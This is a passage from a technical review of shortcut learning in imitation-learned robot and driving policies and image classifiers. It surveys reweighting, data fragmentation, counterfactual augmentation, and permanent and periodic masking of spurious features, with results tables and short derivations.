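The first three steps took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset. The method was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on its hardest standard benchmark, which has dense traffic. The table gives the share of episodes each policy completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Policy | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
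| Latest image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several past images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several past images, weighted frames | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| Several past images, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |

When speed was available, adding past images made the ordinary policy worse, and the weights only brought it back to the level of a policy that saw just the latest image. Without speed, the policy needed past images to judge motion, and the weights added 11 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also improved results on three simulated walking and running robots. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) later reported that a new network design outperformed existing methods on CARLA and on simulated robots, in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*.

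The choice of frames matters. Boosting, a standard technique that repeatedly gives more weight to whatever the current policy gets wrong, completed only 3% of episodes with speed. The weights must also be moderate, because when Wen and colleagues made them too large, the policy neglected ordinary driving and sometimes failed to stay in its lane. The method did not remove all copying. Its policies' actions were still easier to predict from their own past actions than the expert's were.

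### Fragmented robot datasets

In robot data, the shortcut often comes from combining recordings made in different places. Xing and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one of the sub-datasets they examined, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. A policy can therefore identify the task from the background or camera angle. When the researchers asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

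They calculated how strongly such a mixture links the factors that matter for the task, such as the object's position, to those that do not, such as the viewpoint. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no positions or viewpoints in common, and that the two factors vary independently within each. The normalised mutual information is then

4/(H + 4)

where H is the total variety of both factors in both sub-datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, H is 0 and the dependence is complete. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in every combination, H is 8 and the dependence falls to 0.33. Values that both sub-datasets share weaken it further.

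To test this, Xing and colleagues trained three policies on the simulated bowl tasks that Gerigk and colleagues later adopted. The training data had two halves, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of viewpoints. Widening the range of viewpoints within each half, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut behaviour in all three policies. As the data improved, the policies stopped following the viewpoint before they became able to complete the crossed tasks. More varied bowl positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the third, which saw only images.

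The researchers then tried to correct the real robot that had followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. People watched each trial and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none. The original policy averaged 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of crossed trials. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints lowered the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%. The new object linked the two sets of recordings, so the viewpoint no longer determined the task in the training data. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

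Xing and colleagues recommend varying viewpoints, backgrounds and tasks independently within each sub-dataset and making sure the most important factors overlap between sub-datasets. If a factor is hard to vary or not essential, they suggest keeping it the same everywhere so that it cannot indicate the task.

### When more data does not help

s depends on the share of exceptions but not on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same proportions leaves the shortcut's contribution unchanged. Most of the additional hours of driving that made the inertia problem worse had these same proportions. Fifty new recordings in which the cue and the action disagree can reduce the shortcut's contribution more than thousands in which they agree.

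Extra variety can also hurt performance if the variation depends on the task. Xing and colleagues increased the viewpoints in one simulated dataset from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on the crossed test because each viewpoint identified a single task. The ten viewpoints would have helped if every task had appeared from all of them.

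Some developers of robot policies have responded by using less of the available data. Xing and colleagues note that the RT-X policies used only 11 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment. They also describe Re-Mix, which uses distributionally robust optimisation to set how often each source of robot data is sampled. Reweighting the sources can reduce the influence of a badly fragmented one, but it cannot add combinations that nobody recorded.

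Gerigk and colleagues trained robot policies on identical data, but the policies had very different shortcut rates. The policy built on Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model with the best general benchmark scores, still had a high shortcut rate. A developer therefore cannot infer from the dataset alone, or from the quality of the pretrained model, that a policy has seen enough variation.

### Pruning examples

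Pruning removes examples that support the shortcut, which raises the share of exceptions. If the correlation is strong, fully balancing the data requires removing nearly all of it. The brake light recording, for example, would shrink from 1,000 frames to 40. If a small number of examples caused most of the shortcut learning, a developer could remove only those and keep most of the data.

*Mind the Tail* (2026) provides some evidence that individual examples differ in this way. Its method selects small training sets from Waterbirds to cover a wide range of visual concepts. Exceptions made up 18.8% of the images it selected, compared with less than 10% for other selection methods. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% when the random selection had the same mix of groups as the paper's method. With that mix held fixed, choosing easy images gave 64.0%, but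 choosing difficult ones gave only 52.2%, which cancelled the benefit of the better mix.

This suggests removing difficult examples first. With Just Train Twice, by contrast, swapping images within a group hardly mattered, but the network still trained on the full dataset. *Mind the Tail* chose small sets from scratch, so its results do not show that removing a few examples from a full dataset would be enough.

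### Generating the missing combinations

Counterfactual examples change the shortcut but keep the right answer the same. Adding a copy of every recording with the shortcut reversed would make r 50% and s zero without discarding any data. Adding such copies can also help when the original data contain no exceptions.

The method of Luo and colleagues generates images without being told what the shortcut is:

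1. Group the images within each class by visual similarity, using a pretrained image model. On Waterbirds, these clusters matched the real backgrounds closely, with a purity of 93.7%.
2. Fine-tune an image generator so that it can produce each kind of image on request.
3. Generate as many new images as there are real ones, favouring the rare clusters, and train a classifier on both.
4. Generate a second set, balanced across clusters, and use it to retrain the last layer as in Deep Feature Reweighting.

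The method works only if the shortcut is visually obvious enough to form clusters. A rare cluster may instead reflect an unusual pose or lighting, and then the extra images do not target the shortcut.

For robots, the edited image must still match the recorded movement. Xing and colleagues did this in two ways, first by using an image model to redraw every frame from the other camera's viewpoint. This lowered the real robot's shortcut score from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success on crossed trials from 20% to 55%. Redrawing was less effective than recording a third object, but it required no new demonstrations.

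In the second technique, Xing and colleagues swapped objects between scenes. Software cut out the target object, filled in the background, pasted a different object in the same place and put the original elsewhere as a distraction. The recorded movement then matched the new object. In an experiment with a banana and a watermelon, each recorded from its own viewpoint and against its own background, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. They have not tried either technique on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where they expect the computing required and visual flaws in the edited images to be significant obstacles.

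## What happens when the shortcut is removed from the input for good?

Permanent masking hides a shortcut feature from the policy during both training and deployment. The policy cannot rely on a feature it never receives, so the method works even when the shortcut and the right action agree in every recording, leaving no exceptions to reweight. Masking also prevents the shortcut from reducing the gradient available for learning the core feature.

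The hard part is choosing a mask that removes the shortcut without hiding anything the policy needs. De Haan and colleagues chose their masks by testing them, which required either a reward signal or an expert to query.

### Varying the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose the mask from recordings alone, if the experimenter can control how each recording begins. They distinguish a system's state (the variables that govern how it moves) from the observation, which may contain other things. In the driving example, the obstacle's position belongs to the state, while the dashboard light is only part of the observation.

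They assume that the expert responds only to observations that reflect the state. If a feature influences the expert's actions, some state variable must therefore be statistically linked both to that feature and to an action. Later in an episode nearly everything passes this test, because the light, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle all depend on what happened earlier. At the first moment, only the way the episode was set up can link them, and drawing the starting state at random breaks that link. The method has five steps:

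1. Train a network to compress images into a few separate factors and to reconstruct the images from them.
2. Record the expert many times, each time from a randomly drawn starting state.
3. For each factor, look for a starting-state variable that is statistically dependent with both the factor's first value and one of the expert's first H actions.
4. Keep the factor if there is such a variable, and mask it if there is none.
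5. Train the policy on images reconstructed without the masked factors.

Suppose each driving recording starts with an obstacle at a random distance. The driver has not reacted yet, so the light's first value does not depend on the distance, and the algorithm therefore masks the light. The obstacle stays visible because both its image and the driver's braking a moment later depend on the distance.

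Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings grows without limit, the algorithm almost surely keeps every factor that influences the expert. The proof has several conditions:

- The random starting states must cover the whole range of possible states. If every recording began identically, the starting state would be independent of everything and the algorithm would mask every factor.
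- Causes must work the same way at every time step, since the algorithm tests only the first one.
- The expert must respond only to observations that reflect the state, and must do so within H steps.
- Causal links must show up as statistical dependence, and the probability distributions involved must be continuous.

The guarantee does not prevent the algorithm from also keeping features that the expert ignores. For example, an obstacle's shadow depends on the obstacle's position, so it would pass the test even if the driver never looked at it. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that randomising the start never makes the algorithm keep a factor it would otherwise have masked, and that in some systems it makes the algorithm mask more factors.

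The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks with the expert's previous action drawn in a corner of the image. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, a square changed colour with the previous force. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the position of a red dot showed the two previous torques. The policies learned from 1,000 expert recordings in CartPole and 2,000 in Reacher. In both tasks the masked policy did much better than ordinary behavioural cloning and approached the performance of a policy for which the researchers had covered the cue by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, probably because the network had not separated the factors cleanly.

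### Asking the teacher

People who demonstrate a task usually know which objects matter, and *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets them tell the robot. The teacher attaches small printed markers to relevant objects and names objects aloud while demonstrating. Software then finds these objects in the camera images and sets every pixel outside their bounding boxes to zero.

Dai and colleagues use linear algebra to explain why more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. Suppose that a bowl always stands 20 cm to the left of the cup that the robot should pick up. If c is the cup's position and b the bowl's, then c = b + 20 in every recording, and the rule

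target = wc + (1 − w)(b + 20)

reproduces every demonstration whatever the value of w. The intended rule has w = 1, and a rule that looks only at the bowl has w = 0. Deleting the bowl from the images leaves only the intended rule.

The markers and spoken hints are not available once the robot works alone, so *CIVIL* has a second training phase, in which another network learns to extract from the full image the features that the first network extracted from the masked one. This is weaker than permanent masking because the bowl still appears in the finished robot's input, and success depends on how well the second network has learned to ignore it.

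The researchers tested *CIVIL* on four real-robot tasks, deliberately adding spurious correlations to the training data. In one task, a tomato can was always present when the robot stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle was always present when it scooped meat. When the researchers broke these correlations, *CIVIL* succeeded more often than two alternative methods on all four tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task.

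In a user study, ten people had five minutes to use markers and speech to teach the robot to place a cup under a coffee machine, and five minutes to teach it without them. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the markers and speech and 11 without. The researchers then trained each method on about seven minutes of pooled demonstrations. *CIVIL* succeeded in over 77% of trials and ordinary cloning in about 40%. But the markers also gave the network exact object positions to learn from, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from masking.

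A teacher may also forget an object or name the wrong one. Forgetting an object can delete a core feature, the mistake that Pfrommer and colleagues' guarantee rules out.

### Deleting the robot's position readings

A developer can also remove a whole sensor from the input. Most robot policies receive proprioceptive readings, such as joint angles and gripper position, along with camera images. If every demonstration uses the same table height, the policy can learn to close the gripper at a certain height and make little use of the object's position.

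Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* by fine-tuning π0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, all on a table 80 cm high. They then changed the table's height. The results table shows the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Policy input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and position readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
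| Same, with readings shifted to match the new table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same, with random noise of up to 5 cm in the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, the researchers corrected the height reading and the policy succeeded every time. This shows that the policy could handle the new images and had failed because of the incorrect reading.

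Across several tasks, removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when objects moved horizontally. It barely affected success under the training conditions. On five real tasks, success rates with and without the readings differed by at most 3.3 percentage points, and on a simulated benchmark they averaged 93.8% with the readings and 94.5% without. Collecting more varied data helped much less. A policy trained with the readings at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm succeeded in only 11.7% of trials at 72 and 90 cm.

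Removing the shortcut works only if the remaining input is enough to choose the action. The policy must output how far to move the gripper from its current position. If it outputs changes in joint angles instead, the same image calls for different changes at different table heights, and the policy cannot compute them without the current angles. Policies without the readings that output joint angles or absolute gripper positions succeeded every time in training conditions but never at new heights or positions. The cameras must also show everything relevant. With only an overhead camera, success was 21.7% at new heights and 13.3% at new horizontal positions.

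When the robot had two wide-angle wrist cameras, also removing the overhead camera improved its performance. On a table 100 cm high, success rose from 0% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues think the overhead images had become too unlike those in training. An overhead view can also reveal where the arm is, so it may have partly replaced the deleted readings. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Policies that rely on images alone may also need more training when the robot and table are moved to a new background.

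Position readings are also useful for precise control, and earlier studies disagree about whether policies do better with them. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that policies with the readings performed 15.8% worse than policies with images alone. To find out when the harm occurred, they let an images-only policy carry out an assembly task and, for ten steps at a time, handed control to a policy with the readings. The switch made little difference while the robot continued a steady movement, but performance dropped noticeably when the robot had to locate its next target.

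One method keeps the robot's position readings but changes the training. It estimates the probability that the robot is changing from one movement to another, and as that probability rises, it reduces the updates to the part of the network that processes the readings. The resulting policies outperformed those that used images alone, so deleting the readings had discarded useful information. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) also treats position readings as both control information and a possible shortcut, and examines whether a humanoid's starting pose can determine which kind of action it chooses.

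### Masks that a network computes

In the *CIVIL* experiments, the bowl was a distraction when the robot had to pick up a cup, but it was the target when the robot had to pull the bowl to the centre of the table. A robot that does both tasks needs a mask that changes with the instruction.

Sun and colleagues train a network to predict such a mask from the camera image and the instruction. People mark the relevant regions in a few frames of each training video, and software extends the marks to the rest. The mask gives every pixel a relevance between 0 and 1 but deletes nothing. During fine-tuning of the robot policy, an extra loss penalises differences between the mask and the policy's attention over the image. The finished policy runs on full images without the mask.

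On five real tasks, each with 300 demonstrations and 30 trials per condition, the extra loss raised π0.5's average success rate from 60% to 69% in familiar scenes and from 27% to 53% in altered scenes. Four alterations were added objects, such as socks on the table where the robot folded a garment. The fifth was an open cabinet door that had been closed throughout training. These tests measure resistance to distraction. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts than a crossed test because nothing in the altered scenes pointed to a particular wrong action.

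In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a mask without human labels. A common design multiplies the image s by a mask M(s), so the policy becomes π(M(s) ⊙ s), where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The network that computes M(s) is trained together with the policy.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that this design is circular. The mask is meant to help the policy generalise, but the network that computes it takes the whole image as input and may itself fail to generalise to new ones. For example, the network might learn to keep a coin visible against the training backgrounds but remove it when the background is new. The policy would then fail even if it had simply learned to go to the coin.

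Their alternative masks connections inside the policy network, which divides the image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them. In the first layer, the decision to block the connection between two patches depends only on those patches, so a change elsewhere in the image cannot affect it. In later layers, a patch can contain information from other patches, but only through connections that remained open. Training adds the penalty (α − k)², where k is the share of all possible paths through the network that are open and α is a target, usually 5%.

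Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten video games and tested them on 100 unseen levels. The table gives the average score on unseen levels over ten training runs for four of the games.

| Game | No mask | Mask computed from the whole image | Masked connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| Chaser | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| CoinRun | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
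| Maze | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |

The mask computed from the whole image lowered the average score in six of the ten games, although several of these differences were within the noise. Masked connections gave a higher score than either alternative in all ten games. The improvement was small in Maze, where the agent needs to see most of the image to plan a route.

Better generalisation explains only part of the improvement. In Dodgeball, masking connections also raised the score on the training levels, from 5.33 to 13.24. The score on unseen levels was 83% of the training-level score with masking and 72% without it.

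### Information that a mask leaves or removes

Masking a shortcut may fail because something else in the observation carries the same information. For example, a driving policy that needs several past frames can still detect from them that the car is slowing down, even when the dashboard is covered.

The same object can also matter in one camera's view and not in another's. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests trained robot policies with parts of their camera images erased. Erasing the robot's fingers from the view of the whole scene hardly affected success, but erasing them from the wrist camera's view cut success to 25.3% for π0.5 and 12.7% for GR00T. Erasing the objects from the wrist view cut it to at most 2.7%, even though the other camera still showed them. Both policies had trained on complete images, so these results show what they had learned to depend on. Policies trained without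 the fingers in view might have learned to do the tasks without them.

### How removing a cue can lower accuracy

Removing a spurious feature may lower accuracy because the core features are noisy, or because the removal damages them. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that accuracy can drop even when the core features are noiseless and the removal leaves them intact. Their smallest case has two core features and one training example, and can be framed as a driving problem.

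Suppose that the right braking force is y = 2a + 2b, where a is the closeness of an obstacle and b is the steepness of the descent. A warning lamp has brightness s = a + αb, so it contains no information that a and b do not already provide. The only training example comes from a flat road, with a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero in a linear problem. The calculation is short:

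1. Without the lamp, the weight on a must be 2. The weight on b stays at zero, because the training data contain no slope. The model predicts 2a.
2. With the lamp, the weights on a and s must add up to 2. The sum of squares is smallest when each is 1, so the model predicts a + s.
3. Replacing s with a + αb turns this prediction into 2a + αb.
4. The correct weight on b is 2. The model without the lamp is off by 2, and the model with the lamp is off by |α − 2|.

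Removing the lamp therefore increases the error whenever α lies between 0 and 4. When the car approaches an obstacle on a slope and a = b = 1, the right force is 4. If α is 1.5, the model with the lamp predicts 3.5 and the model without it predicts 2. If α is −1, the model with the lamp predicts only 1, so removing the lamp reduces the error.

The general result covers linear models with noise-free data, fewer training examples than features, and weights with the smallest sum of squares. Let θ be the true weights on the core features, and let β be the weights that produce the cue from them. The matrix Π projects onto the directions in which the training data vary, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the test data, where z is the vector of core features. Then U = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π) measures how much the test data vary in directions that the training data never showed. The model gives the cue the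 weight

w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

and including the cue changes the expected squared error by

w²βᵀUβ − 2wβᵀUθ

Removing the cue increases the error exactly when this quantity is negative. This requires that the cue be related to the answer in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the seen part, and that w not be too large. In the driving example, w is 1 and the quantity is proportional to α² − 4α, which is negative for α between 0 and 4.

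Khani and Liang also prove that even when the data are balanced so that the cue and the answer are independent, whether removing the cue helps depends on the other features. But if the cue can take any value in its range regardless of the core features, the model without it always has the lower worst-case error. For example, if a car's warning lamp might break, the driver would be better off with a model that never used it.

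They found the same trade-off in small neural networks. They trained one on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick, and gave it a separate input that indicated whether the person was wearing earrings. The table shows its accuracy before and after they removed that input.

| Group | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% |
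| Neither | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, while accuracy on the worst group rose by almost 26 points. That group still had by far the lowest accuracy, perhaps because the earrings remained visible in the photographs. Removing words for identity groups from the input of a toxic-comment classifier also lowered accuracy by about one point, from 90.1% to 89.0%. In another experiment, removing hair colour as an input made the lipstick network more sensitive to earrings.

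The loss of accuracy shrinks as training data grow, because fewer directions remain unseen. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without that input on both sets. Its average accuracy was 83.2%, close to the original 83.5%, and it kept nearly all of the improvement on people who wore only earrings.

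## Does it help to hide the shortcut only some of the time?

Periodic ablation masks a feature on only some training steps, with the aim of training a policy that can use the feature but can also act without it. Gerigk and colleagues point out that permanent masking can remove information that other tasks require. In *ReViP* (2026), for example, masking a robot's readings of its own position lowered the success of vision-language-action models on all four parts of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The drop was larger on tasks where the robot has to keep track of its progress.

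Developers can choose when to hide the feature in four ways. Random dropout hides it in randomly chosen training examples. *SLA* (2026), a robot policy, omits the position readings from random examples throughout training and restores them when the robot is in use. A fixed schedule hides the feature at set times. *FACTR* (2025) begins training with blurred or low-resolution camera images and gradually sharpens them, so that the policy first learns to use the forces on the robot's arm. Late masking trains the policy normally, then hides the feature in a short final phase. State-dependent masking hides the feature whenever the task reaches a certain stage, such as when the gripper has closed around an object.

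### Setting the shortcut to zero

The two-feature model of gradient descent, in which the core feature is 1 or −1 and the shortcut is 3 or −3, shows what masking does to a shortcut's weight. As before, c and s are the amounts that the core feature and the shortcut add to the margin. If training sets the shortcut to zero with probability p, the average logistic loss is

L = (1 − p) log(1 + e^(−(c + s))) + p log(1 + e^(−c))

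Gradient descent with very small steps then increases c and s at these rates:

- c grows at (1 − p)/(1 + e^(c + s)) + p/(1 + e^c)
- s grows at 9(1 − p)/(1 + e^(c + s))

The second term in the first rate comes from the masked examples and does not contain s, so the policy keeps learning the core feature from them however strong the shortcut has become. The masked examples contribute no gradient to the shortcut's weight, because the shortcut's value in them is zero. In all the other examples the shortcut is right, so its weight never shrinks.

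It does grow more and more slowly. The relation between the two contributions follows from the rates:

1. Once c is large, dividing the second rate by the first gives ds/dc ≈ 9(1 − p)/((1 − p) + pe^s).
2. When s is also large, this is close to 9(1 − p)/(pe^s).
3. Integrating gives e^s ≈ 9c(1 − p)/p, and therefore s ≈ ln(9c(1 − p)/p).

The shortcut's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the core feature's. If training masks the shortcut in half of the examples, solving the equations numerically gives s = 3.0 when c = 2 and s = 3.6 when c = 4. If the correlation reverses after training, the policy chooses the right action when c is larger than s, which happens once c passes about 3.5. Without masking, s is always nine times c, so the policy would still choose the wrong action after the reversal, however long it trained.

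### Early or late

The table compares schedules for hiding the shortcut, using the same model. Every policy trains for the same total time, which is twice as long as the core feature needs to reach a contribution of 4 on its own. The first three policies train with the shortcut hidden for half of that time.

| When training hides the shortcut | c | s | Margin if the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
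| First half of training | 4.24 | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| Random half of the examples | 4.05 | 3.66 | 0.4 |
| Second half of training | 4.03 | 5.71 | −1.7 |
| Never | 0.70 | 6.34 | −5.6 |

Hiding the shortcut at the start of training works best because the policy learns the core feature first, which reduces the loss and leaves little gradient for the shortcut when it appears. Hiding it later strengthens the core feature but leaves the shortcut's weight unchanged. The benefit of hiding it early fades, though, because once the shortcut is visible, its weight still grows nine times as fast as the core feature's. After about 14 times as much training with the shortcut visible as with it hidden, the policy would again fail if the correlation reversed.

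### Random values and other losses

Replacing the shortcut with a random value directly penalises reliance on it. If the replacement is equally likely to be 3 or −3, it indicates the wrong action half the time, so a fraction p/2 of the examples become exceptions. The formula for rebalanced data then applies with r = p/2, and s settles at ½ ln((2 − p)/p) however large c becomes. For p = 0.5, this limit is 0.55, whereas s reaches 3.6 and is still rising when the replacement is zero.

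The difference depends on the loss function. Logistic loss never punishes a margin for being too large, but robot policies that output continuous movements often train with losses that punish overshooting, such as squared error. Suppose that the contributions should add up to 1. With zeros as replacements, the loss is proportional to

(1 − p)(c + s − 1)² + p(c − 1)²

Both terms are zero only when c = 1 and s = 0. Masking with zeros therefore removes the shortcut's contribution entirely in this case, if the core feature is enough to determine the action. Without masking, training stops at c = 0.1 and s = 0.9.

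### Hiding every feature at random

A developer who does not know which feature is the shortcut can randomly hide each feature some of the time. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* (2020) shows that in linear regression, replacing hidden values with the feature's average has the same effect as training on the original data with an added penalty. This penalty is high when the contributions of different features tend to cancel. For two almost perfectly correlated features, it is lowest when both contribute equally, so in the two-feature model it would move the shortcut's share from 9/10 towards 1/2. If the shares were equal and the correlation then reversed, the two contributions would cancel and the policy would have no basis for choosing.

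Many software libraries instead set hidden values to zero and scale up the visible ones. The paper proves that this amounts to penalising each squared weight in proportion to the feature's average squared value. This penalty also favours equal contributions from correlated features, but it is larger for features whose average is far from zero, so the result can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as where a temperature scale puts zero. In neural networks trained on three datasets of loan, income and customer records, more masking lowered the corresponding penalties, but predictive performance tended to get worse.

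*SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot policy that trains first with random masks and then on complete inputs. Its model also uses squared error, and the right action depends on an instruction that a visual cue duplicates. If the cue is three times as large as the instruction's signal, training only on complete inputs gives the cue a contribution of 0.9 and the instruction 0.1. If training first hides each of them 30% of the time for long enough, both contributions approach 0.59. Their sum is then above the correct total of 1, and training on complete inputs reduces the cue's contribution to 0.43 and the instruction's to 0.57. The error is then zero and further training changes nothing, so the benefit of early masking is permanent in this model.

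### Past positions and Atari objects

*ChauffeurNet* trains a driving policy with the car's past positions hidden in half of the examples. It tests the finished policy in 20 simulated scenarios with and without a stop sign, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. The policy behaves correctly in all of them, which suggests that it responds to the signs and vehicles themselves.

It is unknown how much of this is due to the dropout, because the developers included it in every version they tested. The final version was also trained with artificial deviations from the expert's path and with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Dropout also had a drawback in training examples without the past positions. Those positions indicate the car's speed, so without them the network's predictions of how far along the road the car would be next were very uncertain.

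*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) does isolate the effect of masking. Its method, OREO, hides whole objects without being told which one is the shortcut:

1. Train a network to compress each image into a grid of cells and to label each cell with one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code.
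2. For every training image, drop each code with probability 0.5 and set all cells with a dropped code to zero.
3. Double the values of the remaining cells, so that the average input to the next layer stays the same.
4. Train the policy to predict the expert's action from the masked grid. The finished policy receives the whole grid.

The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the expert's previous action printed on the screen, the same shortcut de Haan and colleagues used. The scores in the table are averages over eight training runs, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

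| What training hides | Mean over games | Median over games |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| A square patch of the image | 69.5% | 42.0% |
| Individual units of the grid | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Square blocks of the grid | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| All cells with the same code (OREO) | 105.6% | 51.2% |

Hiding single units helps less, perhaps because neighbouring units contain much of the same information. The median improved far less than the mean, so a minority of games account for much of the gain. OREO also helped where nobody had added a shortcut. In the CARLA driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, success rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles. None of these figures measures how much the Atari policies still relied on the printed action.

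### Hiding what a classifier already uses

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, apply late masking to image classifiers. Like OREO, their method does not need to know the shortcut:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, calculate a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the classifier's answer.
3. Black out every region whose value is more than two standard deviations above the image's average.
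4. Train the classifier for one more epoch on the masked images, with a small learning rate.

On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The best competing method that also used no group labels, even to choose its settings, reached 55.0%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 80.8% to 86.4%, and group DRO reached 89.3%. These figures come from a version of Waterbirds that the researchers corrected by removing images whose backgrounds already contained other birds and fixing the labels of some land birds. Ordinary training's 80.8% on this version is about 20 points above the originally published figure.

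In a test with handwritten digits, a small blue square appeared in 99% of one class's training images and 1% of the other's. MaskTune did much better than masking random regions, so the choice of region mattered as well as the extra training.

Late masking worked better in these results than the two-feature model would suggest, perhaps because the classifiers had already learned the core feature in the first phase, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for Waterbirds, and only needed to give it more weight. The final phase must be short. Training for more than one epoch, or with a larger learning rate, made the classifier forget useful features it had learned.

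The heat map marks whatever the classifier relies on, so the method hides the core feature if the classifier relies on it. It also cannot hide a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as a slight tint from a particular camera. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested only classifiers. A policy trained on frames with the obstacle blacked out, but with "brake" kept as the right action, would learn to brake for something else.

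### Hiding a camera after the grasp

In Peng and colleagues' training data, each object always went to the same place, so the wrist camera's close-up view of the object predicted the destination as well as the instruction did. They fine-tuned π0.5 with the wrist view masked while the gripper was closed, then tested it on new pairings of familiar objects and destinations. This is a crossed test, although they report only success rates. They also trained some of their policies on demonstrations that software had split into separate steps, such as picking up and placing.

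| Training data | Wrist view after the grasp | Familiar tasks | New spatial combinations | New goal combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations | Visible | 97.4% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| Whole demonstrations | Masked | 96.5% | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| Whole demonstrations and separate steps | Visible | 96.6% | 51.6% | 67.5% |
| Whole demonstrations and separate steps | Masked | 96.7% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

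The mask alone raised success on the new combinations by 12 and 20 percentage points and lowered it on familiar tasks by about one point. It still helped when the training data included separate steps. On a real robot, the two measures together raised success on new combinations from 35.0% to 82.5% and lowered it on familiar tasks from 93.7% to 88.7%. Peng and colleagues do not report the effect of the mask alone on the real robot.

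Peng and colleagues also removed each camera from the ordinary π0.5. Its success rate was below 3% in every category of task without the wrist view, and between 22% and 78% without the other camera. They take this as evidence of a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence than the new combinations, because the robot also needs the wrist view to grasp objects. Even a policy that always followed the instruction would probably fail without it.

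During fine-tuning, the mask hides the wrist view in every placing phase. The view stays on in use, so the policy then receives an input during placing that was always missing from that phase in fine-tuning. Random dropout would avoid this mismatch because the policy would train both with and without the view. The results suggest that π0.5 worked despite the mismatch, perhaps because its earlier training had included wrist views throughout.

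### What a mask adds to the input

In the two-feature model, zero is a neutral value halfway between 3 and −3, but in real inputs it often has a meaning. For a driving policy, a speed of zero means that the car has stopped. If the brake light is encoded as 1 for on and 0 for off, setting that input to zero means that the light is off.

In the brake light recording, masking a random half of the frames in this way would raise the share of braking frames among those with a dark light from about 1% to 12%. But braking would still follow a lit light 95% of the time, because the mask never turns the light on. The policy would therefore learn to rely less on a dark light but would still rely on a lit one as much as before. One remedy is to give the policy the mask as an extra input, as de Haan and colleagues did, so that it can distinguish masked values from real ones.

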